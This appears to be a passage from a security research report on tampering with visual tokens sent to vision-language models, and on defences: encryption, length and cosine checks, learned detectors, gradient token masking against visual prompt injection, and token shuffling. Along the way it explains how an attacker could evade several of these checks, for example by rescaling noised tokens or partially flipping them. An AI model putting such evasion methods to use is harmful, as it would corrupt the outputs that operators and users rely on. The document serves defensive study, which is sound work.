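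Much of the measured delay comes from the handshake, and MQTT messages are usually short, so these figures don't show how long it takes to encrypt 5 MB. A rough count of operations helps here. ChaCha20, one of the TLS 1.3 ciphers, performs about 1,000 simple operations per 64-byte block, which makes about 80 million for the receipt. Computing the tags takes fewer. In the vision encoder, the four 1,280 × 1,280 matrices of each attention step alone require

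4,900 patches × 32 layers × 4 × 1,280² ≈ 1.0 trillion multiplications

A device that can run the encoder can also encrypt its output, because encryption takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the work. Much smaller devices already encrypt their data. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) describes how ESPHome, software for home-automation microcontrollers, uses the cipher ChaCha20 with Poly1305, which computes the authentication tag. The combination suits processors that have no special hardware for AES, the other common cipher.

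The handshake happens once per connection, so a camera that keeps its connection open can send many images without repeating it. A device that reconnects can reuse a key from the earlier connection. *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers* (2026) treats this as the less demanding case and measures full handshakes instead.

### Simple checks on the received tokens

Where no tag is available, or the sender itself may be compromised, the server can compare the tokens with what the encoder normally produces.

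| Alteration | Search for zero vectors | Length | Direction relative to the average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Reveals it | Reveals it | Undefined for a zero vector |
| Gaussian noise as the formula defines it | No | Reveals it in most cases | Might reveal it |
| Noise rescaled to the token's original length | No | No | Might reveal it |
| Sign flip | No | No | Might reveal it |
| Permutation | No | No | No |
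| Genuine tokens of another image | No | No | No |

A server that finds zero vectors can request the image again from the phone. If that isn't possible, it can exclude those positions from attention, which may do less harm than leaving the zeros in place, especially in the 7B Qwen model.

The length check needs a separate threshold for each model. The noise in the central study makes a token about √d times its original length, but the intact visual tokens that Qi and colleagues measured ranged in length from about 10 to 1,000. At LLaVA-1.5-7B's width of d = 4,096, noise would lengthen a token of length 10 to about 640, still within that range. Noise would lengthen tokens that start above about 16 to more than 1,000, so the check would probably still detect an attack on a tenth of the image.

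An attacker who knows about a check on token length can avoid it by scaling each noised token back to its original length. This requires no access to the model and leaves the token's direction random. Much of the damage might remain, because RMSNorm already removes most of the difference in length before the first layer.

### Could the average direction reveal a sign flip?

Suppose the operator computes the average token m from many genuine images and measures each received token's cosine with it:

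cᵢ = vᵢ · m / ( ‖vᵢ‖ ‖m‖ )

A flip turns cᵢ into −cᵢ. The check works if genuine tokens mostly lie on the same side as m and fails if they are spread evenly around zero. Ngnawé and colleagues describe projector outputs as highly correlated, which is encouraging, but this doesn't establish the check's error rates. The check is a proposal, and the following figures are invented to show what it would require.

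If genuine cosines follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2 of the receipt's 1,225 tokens have a negative cosine. Flipping the signs of 122 tokens raises that to about 123, which makes the attack obvious. If the mean is only 0.1, the same flips raise the count from about 194 to 278. This rise would still be clear if tokens varied independently, since chance would move the count by only about 13. But tokens from the same image resemble one another, and an unusual picture, such as a nearly blank page, might produce 278 negative cosines without an attack. The operator would therefore have to measure how much the count varies between genuine images.

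The average should come from other images, not from the received tokens. Flipping 10% of the tokens would shorten the received average by about a fifth without changing its direction much, but flipping more than half would roughly reverse its direction. If the attacker flipped every token, the average would flip too, and each token would match it exactly as well as before.

An attacker could also get around this check by reversing only the part of a token that is at right angles to the average:

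v̂ᵢ = 2(vᵢ · m̂) m̂ − vᵢ

Here m̂ is the average scaled to length 1, which the attacker can estimate from the intercepted tokens. With m̂ = (1, 0), the token (3, −4) becomes (3, 4), and its length and cosine with m̂ stay the same. It would take an experiment to find out whether this partial flip does as much damage as a full one, but it shows that a check on a single statistic is fragile.

### A learned detector

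Yousefi and Debroy built a detector to catch the artificial features that their attacker sends to a split image classifier. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Because the autoencoder trains only on genuine features, it should reconstruct altered features less accurately, and their codes should be far from those of genuine features. The detector combines the reconstruction error and the code's distance with two other measures of reconstruction error that a few large errors barely affect. A second model then checks whether the combination falls outside the normal range.

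The detector uses the two robust measures because noise on the link can look like an attack. A simpler version without them flagged 0.4% of genuine samples on a clean link but 30.1% on a noisy one. Even the lower rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. With one attack in 10,000 transmissions, this version would raise about 40 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

The paper's main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The abstract reports up to 90%, but individual results range from 0.465 to 1.000. The table gives some results for the full detector at the same attack strength.

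| Classifier and split point | Noise on the link | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 18 | Severe | 0.994 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | Moderate | 0.815 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | Severe | 0.555 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | Extreme | 0.465 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | Extreme | 0.943 |

Detection falls from almost perfect to little better than guessing when the VGG19 split point moves by two layers. Yousefi and Debroy attribute this to artificial features resembling genuine ones more closely at deeper layers. The attacker in their tests also knew nothing about the detector and couldn't test alterations against it.

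These are convolutional classifiers working on images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the figures don't carry over to vision-language models. A sign flip might be easier to catch than features from a network trained to imitate genuine ones, but that is a guess. The design would also need to change, because the autoencoder takes a fixed number of inputs and the number of visual tokens varies with the image. The receipt's V contains 2.5 million numbers, 25 times as many as VGG19's features at layer 20. Checking those features took 13 ms on a server with a graphics processor, and checking features four times as large took 47 ms. If the time kept growing in proportion to size, checking the receipt's V would take about 0.3 seconds.

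The noise problem may matter less for ordinary connections. TCP detects most accidental errors and resends the affected data, so noise on the radio link rarely reaches the tokens. Under TLS, a single wrong bit would invalidate a record. Noise-aware detection is therefore mainly useful for systems that deliberately accept damaged features.

### Suppressing suspicious tokens

A server could also neutralise the most influential tokens without first deciding whether an attack has taken place. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localization then Neutralization*, designed a version called Gradient Token Masking for visual prompt injection, in which small pixel changes make a model produce text the attacker has chosen. They found that such attacks often depend on a few visual tokens and stop working when those tokens are set to zero.

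To find these tokens, the method gives each one the score

sⱼ = ‖ ∇ ‖h‖ ‖, where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to token vⱼ

The vector h is the last-layer output from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change in token j affects the length of h. The server computes all scores in one forward and backward pass, sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero and then generates the answer.

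| Attack and model | Attack success without defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| VMA, five goals, Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.54% | 0.00% |
| VMA, five goals, Phi-3-Vision | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| VMA, five goals, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| ImgHijack, specific text, moving patch of 320 pixels | 48.18% | 13.64% |
| UMK, altered image and text | 98.18% | 24.55% |
| BAP, altered image and text | 30.91% | 20.91% |

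The average response time rose only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, and scores on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, barely changed. Moving patches and attacks that also alter the text were harder to stop. In a separate test, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker's text began with the same word as the model's normal answer. The paper leaves testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

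These success rates measure how often the attacker's chosen text or behaviour appears. Even at a rate of zero, the model may answer incorrectly, and correctness is what matters for the untargeted attack in the central study.

The scoring method is also poorly suited to that study's alterations. Because of RMSNorm, a small change has less effect on a longer token vector, so a noised token 45 to 90 times its usual length would tend to score 45 to 90 times lower and escape the defence. Masked tokens are zero vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first RMSNorm divides them by √ε = 0.001, so small changes to them grow a thousandfold. They would probably get the highest scores, but the defence replaces high-scoring tokens with zeros and so would leave them unchanged.

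Flipping a token's sign doesn't change its length, so the scores of flipped tokens are harder to predict. But zeroing 5% of the receipt's tokens would remove only 61, so at least half of the 122 flipped tokens would remain. Zeroing more could itself be harmful, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which tolerates masking badly.

Another possible defence is to train the language model on corrupted tokens. Fan and colleagues' LLaVA models kept their accuracy when trained with reordered tokens, although each token kept its position code. A developer could reverse randomly chosen tokens during training and teach the model to give the same answers as before. This proposal has no measured results yet, and a test would have to include alterations the model had not seen in training and check for lost accuracy on intact tokens.

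### Shuffling tokens for privacy

A sender may shuffle the visual tokens to make it harder for others to reconstruct the image. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) tests this protection on split image classifiers whose transformer encoders divide an image into 196 patches. The attacker is the cloud server, which runs its half of the model correctly but also tries to recover the image.

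An ordinary reconstruction network needs the tokens in their original order, so shuffling them makes its reconstructions much worse. The average structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.700 to 0.246. But each token still contains information about its original position. Leggio and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict that position. They used its predictions to put the tokens back in order, then reconstructed the images about as well as without shuffling.

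They then removed the position information that the encoder adds to each patch and retrained the device's layers to compensate. This kept the similarity below 0.4 with shuffled tokens from a standard vision transformer. A stricter version, which also trained the encoder to mislead a position predictor, reduced the similarity to between 0.21 and 0.29 but lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points compared with the first version.

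Shuffling the tokens would not protect them from alteration, even if the attacker could not undo the shuffle. Choosing 122 tokens at random from the shuffled sequence is equivalent to choosing them at random from the original, so random sign flips would do the same damage once the server restored the order. The optimised selection method in the central study would also select the same tokens, because it doesn't use positions and reordering the rows of V only reorders the rows of Attn(V). Shuffling could make it harder to target a particular part of the image, such as the total on the receipt, but only a tag would reveal an alteration.

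The position predictor could also defend against permutation. A server that should receive tokens in their original order could predict where each one belongs and raise an alarm if many arrive in other positions. This, too, is a proposal, and it would need testing on the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. It would also conflict with the privacy defence, which removes the information the predictor depends on.
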